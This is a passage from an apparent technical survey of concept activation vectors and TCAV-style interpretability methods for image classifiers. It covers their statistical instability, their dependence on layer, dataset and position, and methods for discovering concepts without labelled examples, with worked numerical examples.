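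The two-unit network from earlier, which encodes stripes but uses only the mane, is an even worse case. The gradient of its zebra logit is (0, 2) for every image. With the ideal stripe vector (1, 0), S(x) is 0, and since 0 isn't positive, the TCAV score is 0. This would usually be read as meaning that stripes always count against "zebra". If the estimated vector tilts slightly towards the mane unit, to about (1, 0.01), S(x) is 0.02 and the score jumps to 1. If it tilts the other way, the score returns to 0. Only the average over many CAVs could be near the correct 0.5.

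Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to report whether the bars in generated pictures were horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, independently of their orientation, and the network classified every test picture correctly. TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the three layers, although the sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation. Across repeated CAVs, the scores of irrelevant concepts tended to be 0 or 1 instead of clustering around 0.5.

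Their alternative, integrated conceptual sensitivity, adds up the sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the image's actual activations. If the baseline is the same image with an amount λ of the concept vector subtracted, the result is simply

hₖ(g(x)) − hₖ(g(x) − λv)

which is how much the output drops when that amount of the concept is taken away. For ImageNet's "basketball" class, ball, jersey, floor and hoop all had TCAV scores of 1, while perceived gender scored 0.85 and perceived race 0.91. The new measure put the ball first and the hoop second, and its values for gender and race were indistinguishable from those of vectors trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the network unbiased. But the "apron" and "ping-pong ball" findings also came from counting signs, so the size of those effects is unknown.

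Other researchers have changed the scale. Pahde and colleagues report the distance |TCAV − 0.5|, which makes 0 the neutral value but drops the direction of the effect. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) subtracts 0.5 without taking the absolute value, which keeps the direction. It also replaces the gradient with a step along the concept vector, to account for how nonlinear the later layers are over that distance.

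### α-TCAV

Adding more random pictures doesn't eliminate the instability. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The variance of S(x) shrinks with it, but the variance of the TCAV score often levels off. They attribute this to images whose sensitivity is close to zero, because a tiny change in the vector can flip the sensitivity's sign. They recommend dividing the random pictures among several CAVs and averaging the scores.

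*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) changes the score so that each image contributes Φ(αS(x)) instead of 0 or 1, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A sensitivity of 0 contributes 0.5, while large positive sensitivities still contribute nearly 1 and large negative ones nearly 0. The parameter α sets how steep the transition is, and as α goes to infinity, the score approaches the original TCAV score.

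To choose α, they estimate how uncertain each sensitivity is. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the CAV, which describes how its entries would vary with other example pictures, the standard error of S(xᵢ) is

τᵢ = √(∇hₖ(g(xᵢ))ᵀ Σ ∇hₖ(g(xᵢ)))

and the score for a class of m images is

α-TCAV = (1/m) Σᵢ Φ(κ S(xᵢ)/τᵢ)

The second Σ is a sum over images. With κ = 1, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation either way. Setting κ = 1/√(s − 1) gives the same expected score as averaging over s separate CAVs.

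If every τᵢ in the four-photograph example is 0.1, the standardised sensitivities are 5.2, 1.8, 0.2 and −2.2. With κ = 1 they contribute about 1.00, 0.96, 0.58 and 0.01, so the class score is 0.64 instead of 0.75. Most of the difference comes from photograph 3, whose contribution falls from 1 to about 0.58.

The gain in stability is easiest to see for one image with a true sensitivity of zero. Under the normal model of Schnoor and colleagues, with a fixed number of example pictures, the variances are:

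| Score | Variance |
|---|---|
| TCAV with one CAV from all the pictures | 0.25 |
| Average TCAV over 10 CAVs, each from a tenth of the pictures | 0.025 |
| α-TCAV with κ = 1/3, the value that matches 10 CAVs | 0.016 |
| α-TCAV with κ = 1 | 0.083 |

The matching choice reduces the variance of the averaged score by about a third and needs only one CAV. With κ = 1, the score for such an image is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A probability of this kind should behave this way, but one run can therefore produce 0.9 for a concept with no effect.

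Schnoor and colleagues disagree with the advice to split the pictures into batches, because each smaller batch gives a noisier CAV and pulls the average TCAV score towards 0.5. Suppose the true sensitivity is one standard error above zero when all the pictures go into one CAV. The expected TCAV score is then 0.84, but splitting the pictures into ten batches lowers it to 0.62. The case against splitting seems convincing under their model, as long as the analyst can estimate the covariance well.

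The experiment used photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 redrawn CAVs per setting. α-TCAV with the matching κ had the lowest variance of the methods compared and ordinary TCAV the highest, but the ranking of concepts hardly changed. Accuracy was measured as agreement with the signs from a reference CAV, so the experiment doesn't test whether the attributes affected the classifier. The results shifted noticeably when the reference was built by comparing birds within each species, to keep the mix of species from influencing it, and smoothing can't correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction.

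α-TCAV does not measure importance either, because it compares S(x) with its standard error, not with the size of the logit. A negligible but consistent sensitivity still scores nearly 1 once the CAV is precise enough. With 100 times as many example pictures, τ in the four-photograph example would fall to 0.01, photograph 3 would contribute 0.98, and the class score would return to about 0.74.

### Visual-TCAV

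De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, set out to measure how much a concept contributes to a single prediction and to show where in the picture the network registers it. They compute a difference-of-means CAV and average it over positions, which leaves one weight pᵢ per channel. The concept map at position (r, s) is then

M(r, s) = max(0, Σᵢ pᵢ aᵢ(r, s))

This is almost the formula that Zhou and colleagues used for class maps, but with the concept's weights instead of the class's. De Santis and colleagues rescale the map so that a typical value from the negative example pictures becomes 0 and a typical value from the positive ones becomes 1.

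The map doesn't depend on any class, so they compute the contribution to the class separately:

1. They increase the layer's activations from zero to their actual values in 300 steps and average the gradient of the class logit along the way. Multiplying this average by the activations divides the total change in the logit among channels and positions, a technique called integrated gradients.
2. They keep the positive shares and rescale them so that they add up to 1 for the class whose logit rose most, and to proportionally less for other classes.
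3. They multiply each share by the channel's concept weight (with negative weights set to 0 and the largest to 1) and by the concept map at that position, and add up the results.

For example, suppose a layer has a stripe channel with concept weight 1 and a grass channel with concept weight 0.2, and the concept map is 1 on the left of the picture and 0 on the right. If the stripe and grass channels have shares of 0.5 and 0.1 on the left, and 0.1 and 0.3 on the right, the attribution to "striped" is 1 × (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.52. The right side adds nothing because the map is 0 there.

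In one picture, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian. On this measure, the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit, which is more useful for understanding the error than knowing that spots generally favour dalmatians. For a class-level result, De Santis and colleagues average the attribution over 200 images. When a concept appears in only some pictures of a class, such as pews in churches, they use only those pictures, so the average describes the concept's contribution where it is present.

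They also ran a harsher version of the caption test. They trained five networks on cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with a coloured letter tag on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the pictures, and tested them on pictures with the wrong tags. The attributions broadly followed the loss of accuracy. The network trained with tags on every picture unexpectedly called anything without a "C" or "T" tag a zebra, and its attribution to the "Z" tag was accordingly close to zero.

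Ordinary TCAV gave high scores to both objects and tags in all four networks trained with tags, even where accuracy had collapsed. It had performed well in Kim and colleagues' caption test, and the choice of layer may explain the difference. De Santis and colleagues computed their attributions at the last convolutional layer, just before pooling. If they used the same layer for TCAV and the pooled channels fed the logits directly, each CAV's score could only be 0 or 1, so TCAV could hardly have shown a gradual shift from object to tag.

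The attributions for different concepts can't be added up, because "car" and "wheel" may draw on the same channels, which would then be counted twice. The method also discards all negative shares, so a concept that counts against a class looks the same as an irrelevant one. For the network trained with tags on every picture, a "C" tag was strong evidence against "zebra", which TCAV's sign could show but an attribution towards "zebra" can't.

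## How stable and specific concept vectors are

TCAV and its variants take the concept vector as given, but the vector depends on which pictures the analyst used, which layer the activations came from and what else the pictures showed. Two people who study the same classifier and mean the same thing by "striped" can get quite different vectors, and collecting more pictures removes only some of the causes of the difference.

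### Variation with the pictures drawn

Concept pictures are usually scarce. Broden, a widely used collection of images with concept labels, has about 50 for a typical concept. Random pictures cost almost nothing, so Wenkmann and Garreau studied what happens when their number N grows while the concept pictures stay the same. For a CAV v_N from a logistic probe, they proved that for large N

√N (v_N − v_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

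Here v_∞ is the vector that the probe approaches as the number of random pictures grows without limit, and Σ is a fixed covariance matrix. Their 1/N law follows from this. In that law, the vector's variance means the sum of the variances of its entries. The proof assumes that v_∞ exists and that the random pictures lie on all sides of the concept pictures' average in activation space.

They then trained 50 CAVs at each of several values of N between 10 and 300, for "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", and fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the variance. The fitted curves for the second of ResNet-50's four stages are:

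| Method | Fitted variance | Fall from N = 10 to N = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.01 | 95% |
| Logistic probe | 7.71/N + 0.10 | 86% |
| Linear SVM | 3.01/N + 0.49 | 37% |

An exact 1/N law would give a fall of 97 per cent. The difference of means comes close to this, but the SVM, which the original TCAV code uses by default, hardly follows the law in this range. Analysts who use the SVM therefore can't rely on extra random pictures to make the vector more stable.

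Some variation in the TCAV score remains however many random examples the analyst uses, and the amount differs a lot between applications. For the zebra class and the same ResNet-50 stage, with logistic probes, the fitted curve levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.04, which would rarely change a conclusion. For one layer of a text classifier that judged film reviews, it levels off at 0.15, enough to turn a score of 0.6 into 0.45.

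All of this describes convergence to v_∞, which still depends on the particular concept pictures. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat both sets as random draws. For a difference of means with N random and M concept pictures, the covariance is

Cov(v) = Σ₁/N + Σ₂/M

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances of the activations in the two groups. Suppose the groups vary equally and M is 50. Going from 50 to 500 random pictures then reduces the variance by 45 per cent, and no number of random pictures can reduce it by more than half. At N = 500, the concept pictures account for 91 per cent of the variance. The usual practice of retraining the CAV with new random pictures and the same concept pictures doesn't reveal any of that part, so the t-test on the resulting scores is too optimistic about how well the result would hold up with another 50 photographs of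 stripes. Wenkmann and Garreau found that larger concept sets do give steadier vectors, though a large set can still depict the concept badly.

*Adversarial TCAV* (2020) proposes an early remedy for unstable vectors. It applies small adversarial perturbations (changes designed to mislead the network) to both sets of pictures before recording their activations. It then recomputes the random pictures' activations with the Gram–Schmidt process, a standard way to make vectors perpendicular. This changes the data the vector is supposed to summarise, so a more stable vector isn't necessarily more accurate.

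A vector can also become more precise without becoming more accurate. In the α-TCAV experiment on birds by Schnoor and colleagues, increasing the number of example pictures from 40 to 400 reduced the variance of the class scores for every method, but slightly increased the error against the species-balanced reference for some methods. The vectors were converging on a direction that partly reflected which species had the attribute.

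### The choice of non-concept pictures

In a difference of means, the average of the negative set counts as much as the average of the concept pictures, yet analysts usually give it far less thought. Schnoor and colleagues exploited this in a small image classifier. They manipulated a CAV so that the sensitivities of chosen classes moved towards a chosen sign, which pushes the TCAV scores towards 0 or 1 without changing the classifier. They constructed this worst case in activation space, so it doesn't show how often an innocent choice of photographs would have a similar effect. Still, a TCAV score from someone with a stake in the result is hard to assess without the negative set.

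A choice of negative examples made in good faith can also change what a vector means. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and computed CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures. With random skin photographs as negatives, the probes were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate. With photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent, but vectors with opposite meanings were often the most similar to each other. The vector for "regular vascular structures" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with all the others.

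Nicolson and colleagues suspect that sharing a negative set between concepts makes their vectors similar, and a two-unit example shows how it could. Suppose the average activations are (2, 1) for regular vessels, (2, −1) for irregular vessels and (0, 0) for the shared negatives, which have no visible vessels. The two difference-of-means vectors are then (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.6 because both mostly encode that vessels are visible. Using irregular vessels as the negatives for regular ones instead gives (0, 2), which encodes only the distinction the doctor cares about. Kim and colleagues call this a relative CAV.

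The problem was hard to detect from the TCAV scores. Many were consistent across layers, and the irregular features scored high for the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of medical vectors could produce meaningful scores. That seems right, since even a plausible score is uninformative if the vector has the wrong meaning.

### Disagreement between layers

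Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if adding one to the activations of an earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the other to a later layer:

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every image

A concept vector v₁ in an earlier layer corresponds exactly to a vector v₂ in a later layer if f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every activation vector a in the earlier layer, where f is the part of the network between the two layers. It has been proved that this is possible only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats with period v₁. Ordinary networks are very unlikely to have this form. For example, suppose f replaces negative values with zero and v₁ adds 1 to a unit. If the unit starts at 2, the output rises by 1, but if it starts at −3, the output stays at 0, so no single v₂ matches both cases.

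Exact consistency is a very demanding standard, so how far real vectors fall short matters more than whether they meet it. Near the end of a ResNet-50, vectors for "striped" from different layers agreed better than vectors computed from random pictures. But even a vector optimised to match the earlier layer's vector left some error.

Nicolson and colleagues tested how often this affects conclusions by checking whether each layer's significant TCAV scores fell above or below the average for CAVs trained on random pictures. Their consistency score is 1 if all layers agree on the direction and 0 if they split evenly. The score averaged 0.87 across 16 concepts, six ImageNet classes and eight layers, but 14 per cent of the combinations scored 0.5 or less. With eight significant layers, that means a split of six to two or closer to even.

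Different layers gave conflicting results even when the probes were highly accurate. "Striped" counted in favour of "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it. The probes were over 96 per cent accurate in every layer tested. In the melanoma network, a ruler in the photograph counted towards malignancy in one layer and against it in a later one, although the probes' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. An analyst who tested only one of these layers would have missed the conflict.

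He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the disagreement by merging the layers' vectors into one:

1. For each layer, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses the layer's CAVs into short codes of a common length and can expand them again.
2. They train a second network to bring the codes for the same concept in different layers closer together, and to push them away from the codes of CAVs trained on random pictures.
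3. A third network merges the codes into one. The autoencoders expand it into a vector for each layer, which replaces the original CAV in the TCAV calculation.

The third network's training penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores, and gives this penalty three times the weight of the one for departing from the original vectors. Because the training optimises for lower variance between layers, lower variance isn't independent evidence that the merged vector is better. A vector that scored 1.0 in every layer would have no variance, whether or not the classifier used the concept.

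The disagreement may also be informative. When Nicolson and colleagues synthesised pictures to match their "car" vectors, early layers produced boxy shapes and later layers produced recognisable parts of cars. A classifier might well respond differently to boxy shapes than to car parts. They recommend computing CAVs in several layers and examining the differences, which preserves this information.

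### Overlap between concepts

A vector labelled "red" may also encode something that tends to accompany red. Nicolson and colleagues tested this with Elements, a dataset of generated pictures that each show four objects with controlled colours, shapes and textures. They trained networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively similar in the first network, slightly similar in the second, and almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept in the third.

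The overlap also affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high in the first network, but "red" also scored high in the second. The second network didn't misclassify any of the 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to have used red.

The accuracy figure is weak support for this. In the second version every red object is a triangle, so a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. A striped red square would be a better test. A simpler reason for the overlap is also possible, since the example pictures for "red" appear to follow the same rule as the training pictures. If so, they show only red triangles, and any vector computed from them would partly mean "triangle". Photographs raise the same problem. Nicolson and colleagues found that "sidewalk"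 was similar to "hedge" in ImageNet networks, and many of their hedge pictures showed a hedge beside a path or road.

Vectors for concepts that exclude each other had negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to how the network encodes the colours, but the choice of negative set can also produce it. Suppose three units respond separately to red, green and blue, and the negative set contains the three colours equally. The difference-of-means vector for red is (1, 0, 0) − (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) = (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). Its cosine similarity with the vector for blue is −0.5, even though the units are unrelated.

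The obvious remedy is to find pictures in which one of the correlated concepts appears without the other. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* (2023) takes a similar approach for networks that predict concepts. It trains a separate model for each concept, weights the training loss of pictures that contain only one of the correlated concepts, and reports promising first results. For a CAV, the equivalent would be to add red squares and blue triangles to the example pictures, even if the classifier's training data contained none.

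### Dependence on position

A CAV from a flattened convolutional layer can encode "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues detect this by taking the length of the part of the vector that belongs to each position (r, s):

N(r, s) = √(Σᵢ v(r, s, i)²)

The sum runs over the channels i. If the vector's entries are (0.6, 0.8) on the left and (0, 0) on the right, the lengths are 1 and 0, and nothing on the right can affect the sensitivity. In tests, the map for a single "striped" vector was patchy, with a different pattern for each set of random pictures. The average map over many vectors was nearly uniform, which is another reason not to rely on a single CAV.

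Concept pictures with a consistent layout produce a lasting bias in the concept vector. In the melanoma study, the vector for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the image, which suggested that the borders in the example pictures were mostly there. Randomly flipping the pictures made the probes more accurate but only slightly reduced this concentration, so some of it may have come from the network.

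An analyst may also want to study position. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and computed separate vectors for stripes on the left and on the right. The left vector scored high for that class, while the right vector often did no better than random vectors. Averaging each channel over the grid, as Motzkus and colleagues do, would remove the unwanted bias but also make this test impossible.

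### The dataset that defines the concept

Concept vectors change most when the concept pictures come from another collection. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that classifies scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They computed CAVs for 32 concepts twice, once with pictures from ADE20k and once with pictures from Pascal. Both are labelled collections within Broden. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, which means they were nearly perpendicular. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly below zero for "rock".

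The probes themselves worked well, with an average AUC of 92 per cent on ADE20k and 88 per cent on Pascal. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the contents of the two datasets' pictures differ too much. For instance, dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's.

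Part of the gap could also come from noise. The noise that a probe's weights cancel probably differs between the collections, so two probes could point in different directions even if the concept changed the activations in the same way. Repeating the comparison with differences of means would help separate the two explanations. Either way, an analyst who used the probes' vectors to measure sensitivity could get a different answer from each collection.

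Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using concept pictures that resemble the classifier's training data. This conflicts somewhat with the remedy for overlapping concepts, because pictures that match the training data also reproduce its correlations. A reasonable compromise is to match the type of picture, including framing, resolution and lighting, while varying what else appears with the concept.

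They also recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain. One method explained "bathroom" with toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to predict from a network's activations than "bathroom". This makes it doubtful that the classifier first detects these objects and then infers the room from them. Applying the recommendation strictly would exclude too many concepts, though, since Huang and Chang found that a network can use information that a probe reads poorly.

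### Before trusting a CAV

Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers that apply CAVs to medical images and standard vision datasets, and found that almost none had checked for disagreement between layers, overlap or dependence on position. A careful user could do so as follows:

1. Write down what the concept is being contrasted with, and choose the negative pictures to match. Include pictures in which the concept appears without its usual companions, and vary its position unless position is part of the concept.
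2. Compute vectors in several layers, leaving out any layer that feeds the logits without a further nonlinear step. Use a difference of means if the purpose is to measure sensitivity.
3. Redraw the concept pictures as well as the random ones, and compare the resulting vectors with each other.
4. Test the probes on new pictures. Nicolson and colleagues concentrated on vectors with at least 90 per cent accuracy.
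5. Compute cosine similarities with related and opposite concepts, and map the vector's length by position. If "regular" most resembles "irregular", change the negative set before computing any scores.
6. Repeat the analysis with concept pictures from a second source. If the sign of the effect changes with the source or the layer, report the disagreement instead of an average.

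## Finding concepts without labelled examples

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. An analyst studying how a classifier recognises basketball pictures might test "ball", "hoop" and "wooden floor" and never test anything else. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) found concepts without a prepared list by cutting photographs of a class into pieces and grouping the pieces by the network's activations. For basketball, the most important group showed the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They then inspected 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them.

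The discovery of the groups is more convincing than their ranking. Ghorbani and colleagues ranked them by TCAV score, whereas Schrouff and colleagues' measure, which accounts for size, put the ball first. Still, the method found the jerseys without anyone having to suspect that they mattered. The drawback is that the analyst receives unnamed groups or vectors and has to work out what they represent.

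### Discovery as factorisation

Most discovery methods approximate one large matrix by the product of two smaller ones. The analyst runs the network on many images and records the activations at one layer, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. This gives a matrix A with n rows and m columns. The method then looks for k concepts such that

A ≈ UV

Each of the k rows of V is a concept vector with m entries. U has n rows and k columns, and its entry Uᵢⱼ is the strength of concept j at position i. A concept's strength in an image is the average of its strengths at that image's positions.

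Suppose a layer has three channels and a photograph has three positions, which show a zebra's flank, some grass, and a striped leg standing in grass:

A = [[4, 0, 2], [0, 3, 3], [2, 2, 3]]

Two concepts reproduce this matrix exactly:

V = [[2, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1]] and U = [[2, 0], [0, 3], [1, 2]]

A person would probably call the first row of V "stripes" and the second "grass". The leg is one part stripes and two parts grass, since (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 3).

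Many other pairs of matrices have the same product, so each method needs a constraint to choose between them. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires perpendicular concept vectors and makes each one capture as much of the remaining variation as possible. If the averages are not subtracted first, its second vector in this example is (0.77, −0.60, −0.21), roughly "stripes but not grass", which is awkward to name. Non-negative factorisation allows no negative numbers in U or V, so concepts can only add to each other. The stripes and grass solution is then the only one in this example, apart from changes in scale and order.

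Clustering is stricter because it assigns each position to exactly one concept, so every row of U contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each concept vector is the average of its members. With two clusters, standard k-means groups the leg with the grass. The concept vectors become (4, 0, 2) and (1, 2.5, 3), and the "grass" vector contains some stripes.

### ACE, ICE, CRAFT and MCD

Automated Concept-based Explanations (ACE), developed by Ghorbani and colleagues, finds concepts by clustering image segments. It takes about 50 photographs of a class and divides each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size, clusters the segments by their activations, drops the outliers and computes a TCAV score for each cluster. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge,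 Kühl and colleagues (2025) object that resizing and padding the segments distorts the activations, and that ACE doesn't measure how much information it loses by dropping the outliers.

Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE) leaves the photographs whole and applies non-negative factorisation to the channels just before pooling. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, compared several factorisations and found this one the best for both fidelity to the network and interpretability to people. Because only averaging and a weighted sum follow, ICE can divide the logit among the concepts:

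fₖ(x) ≈ bₖ + Σⱼ ūⱼ (vⱼ · wₖ)

Here ūⱼ is the average strength of concept j over the image's positions, vⱼ is its vector, and wₖ contains the weights for class k. If the zebra weights are (1, 0.6, 0), stripes contribute 1 × 2 = 2 and grass contributes 5/3 × 0.6 = 1.

Concept Recursive Activation Factorization (CRAFT) combines the two approaches by applying non-negative factorisation to the activations of square image crops. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), its main additions are splitting concepts into sub-concepts, estimating importance better, and mapping where each concept occurs. CRAFT assumes non-negative activations, which is true of any network that replaces negative sums with zero. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) describe a ResNet-50 that classified an image of an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski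 pants", which people often wear to shovel snow.

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) allows a concept to have several vectors. The method clusters the activation vectors and runs PCA within each cluster, and each cluster's leading directions span one concept's subspace. "Eye" could then vary in colour without splitting into "blue eye" and "green eye". Another subspace holds whatever the concepts don't cover. Suppose "eye" spans the first two of three channels, the activations are (3, 4, 5) and the class weights are (1, 0.5, 0.2). The eye part, (3, 4, 0), contributes 5 to the logit, and the remainder, (0, 0, 5), contributes 1.

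### Completeness

Completeness is the share of the classifier's behaviour that a set of concepts accounts for. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the idea and measured it by accuracy:

completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of classifier − accuracy of guessing)

If a ten-class network is 90 per cent accurate and predictions from the concept scores alone are 74 per cent accurate, completeness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.8, where 10 per cent is the accuracy of random guessing. ConceptSHAP divides completeness among the concepts by giving each one the average amount it adds to the completeness of sets of the other concepts. If stripes and mane each have a completeness of 0.6 alone and 0.7 together, each gets (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35.

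The measure is generous because it uses the best accuracy that any mapping from concept scores back to activations can achieve. The earlier two-unit network encodes stripes but uses only the mane. Since stripes and manes nearly always occur together, a mapping could turn the stripe score into activation of the mane unit. "Stripes" would then be almost complete on its own, although the classifier doesn't use stripes.

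A stricter test replaces the activations with the reconstruction UV and runs the rest of the network unchanged. In the two-unit network, keeping only the stripes gives a zebra logit of 0, which correctly reveals that the classifier doesn't use them. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove how the errors are related:

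completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The fidelity error is the typical difference between the original output and the output from the reconstruction. The completeness error is the difference that remains with the best possible mapping from concepts to outputs. L is the largest factor by which the rest of the network can magnify a change in the activations. A good reconstruction therefore guarantees completeness, but the concepts can be complete even when the reconstruction is poor.

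Completeness also doesn't establish that the concepts are the right ones. In the zebra photograph, the two clusters don't reproduce A exactly, but they preserve its column averages and therefore the logit. Dividing the logit by ICE's formula gives the first cluster 1/3 × 4 = 1.33 and the second 2/3 × 2.5 = 1.67. Non-negative factorisation gave stripes 2 and grass 1. Both pairs of contributions add up to the logit, but the two methods differ on which concept matters more.

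### Whether people recognise the concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six images and asked which one didn't belong. People answered correctly 99 per cent of the time for ACE's concepts and 97 per cent for hand-labelled ones. When asked to describe a concept in one word, 56 per cent of people on average gave the most common word or a synonym.

Grobrügge and colleagues set a harder task. They highlighted a region of a test image and asked which of five concepts from the same class it belonged to, allowing up to three choices or none. Their method, HU-MCD, finds segments with the Segment Anything Model, a network for outlining objects, and then builds subspaces as MCD does. To avoid resizing the segments, it masks the rest of the image within the network's layers. They tested it on a ResNet-50 with ten ImageNet classes and 400 training images per class.

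*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the language model GPT-4o to list typical attributes of each class, such as a green heron's "yellow legs", and a segmentation model to find them in photographs. It keeps attributes that appear in at least 15 per cent of the class's images and together cover enough of the object. For each attribute, it then computes a difference-of-means CAV from 100 segments showing that attribute and 100 showing others.

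| Study | Method | Correct matches | Concepts rated recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grobrügge and colleagues, 41 people | HU-MCD | 70% | 67% |
| | ACE | 43% | 46% |
| | MCD | 31% | 50% |
| Elisha and colleagues, 58 people | ConEx | 72% | 70% |
| | ACE | 58% | 50% |
| | MCD | 34% | 62% |

The MCD results show why both columns are useful. People often recognised its concepts but couldn't tell them apart, because several concepts for the same class looked alike. The figures for ACE differ by 15 percentage points between the studies, so comparing methods within each study is more informative than the absolute numbers. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20 per cent, the rate for a single random choice, and this raises the averages somewhat.

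The Segment Anything Model learned from outlines that people drew, so its segments would look sensible to people even if the classifier ignored them. Checking that people recognise the concepts therefore has to be combined with testing whether the classifier uses them. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important concepts from images, the network misclassified more than 80 per cent of those it had previously classified correctly. They also pasted pieces of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still recognised more than 80 per cent of these images, so it could sometimes recognise an object from the concepts without its overall shape. HU-MCD did better than ACE and MCD in similar tests, although it only matched MCD in parts of the insertion test.

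### Methods that still begin with a list

ConEx needs no labelled examples, but it gets its list of concepts from GPT-4o instead of discovering them in the activations. GPT-4o takes the place of an analyst who would otherwise write the list. HU-MCD found human hands among the concepts for "tailed frog", presumably because people often hold the frogs in the photographs. A list of a frog's attributes would probably omit hands, and a filter that rewards coverage of the object does not reward them. Elisha and colleagues suggest that concepts closer to human ones may reduce the influence of spurious correlations. Such concepts might reduce that influence on the explanation, but the classifier would still rely on the hands.

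In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) try to trace how concepts develop from layer to layer. They annotated 21 concepts for handwritten digits, from strokes to whole numerals, and 49 for animals. For each filter, they overlay a picture of its learned pattern on the input and record which concepts then receive attention. If attention to concept A at one filter rises and falls across images with attention to concept B at a filter in the next layer, they call the connection a conceptual pathway. People supplied the concepts, so the method discovers only the links between them.

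They then removed nearly 30 per cent of the connections along conceptual pathways in a network trained to tell odd from even digits, and accuracy fell from 99.6 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level of guessing. Removing nearly 95 per cent of the other connections left accuracy at about 60 per cent. This is fair evidence that the pathways matter in a three-layer network.

The animal result is weaker. Accuracy at telling carnivores from herbivores fell as low as 40 per cent. Mu and colleagues interpret this as damage to the network's semantic structure because it is worse than guessing. But the classes split 60 to 40, so a broken network that always gave the rarer answer would also score 40 per cent.

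### Automatic names and wrong names

Researchers usually name a discovered concept by looking at the images in which it is strongest. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2024) automates this with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. The method takes the 100 most relevant images for a vector and ranks 20,000 English words by how well they fit those images.

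In tests on vectors for known classes, the method described "horse" as "equine" but "frog" as "mating", and its first choice for the digit one was "makefile". For a vector that seemed to represent white, it suggested "inbox". These mistakes are easy to spot, but a plausible name is more likely to mislead. Near the start of a ResNet-50, the method described one vector as "underwater" when given whole photographs, but as "blue" when given only the small areas that the layer could respond to. For another vector, the description changed from "insects" to "verde", Spanish for green. Someone who saw only the photographs of insects on leaves would have no reason to doubt "insects". Testing the vector on pictures of red insects and of leaves without insects would help to show whether it represents insects or the colour green.

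Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*, name single channels instead of vectors. For each of 3,840 channels in a ResNet-152, they select 15 image patches, ask GPT-4o for three words about each, and merge words with the same meaning. They report an average of 13 meanings per channel. That number depends partly on the prompt, which produces up to 45 words per channel, so "shark", "blue" and "water" can count as separate meanings even when they describe the same scene. They also compute an entropy score that is higher when the words are spread more evenly across meanings. People who compared 300 pairs of channels agreed with the score 75 per cent of the time about which channel was more ambiguous.

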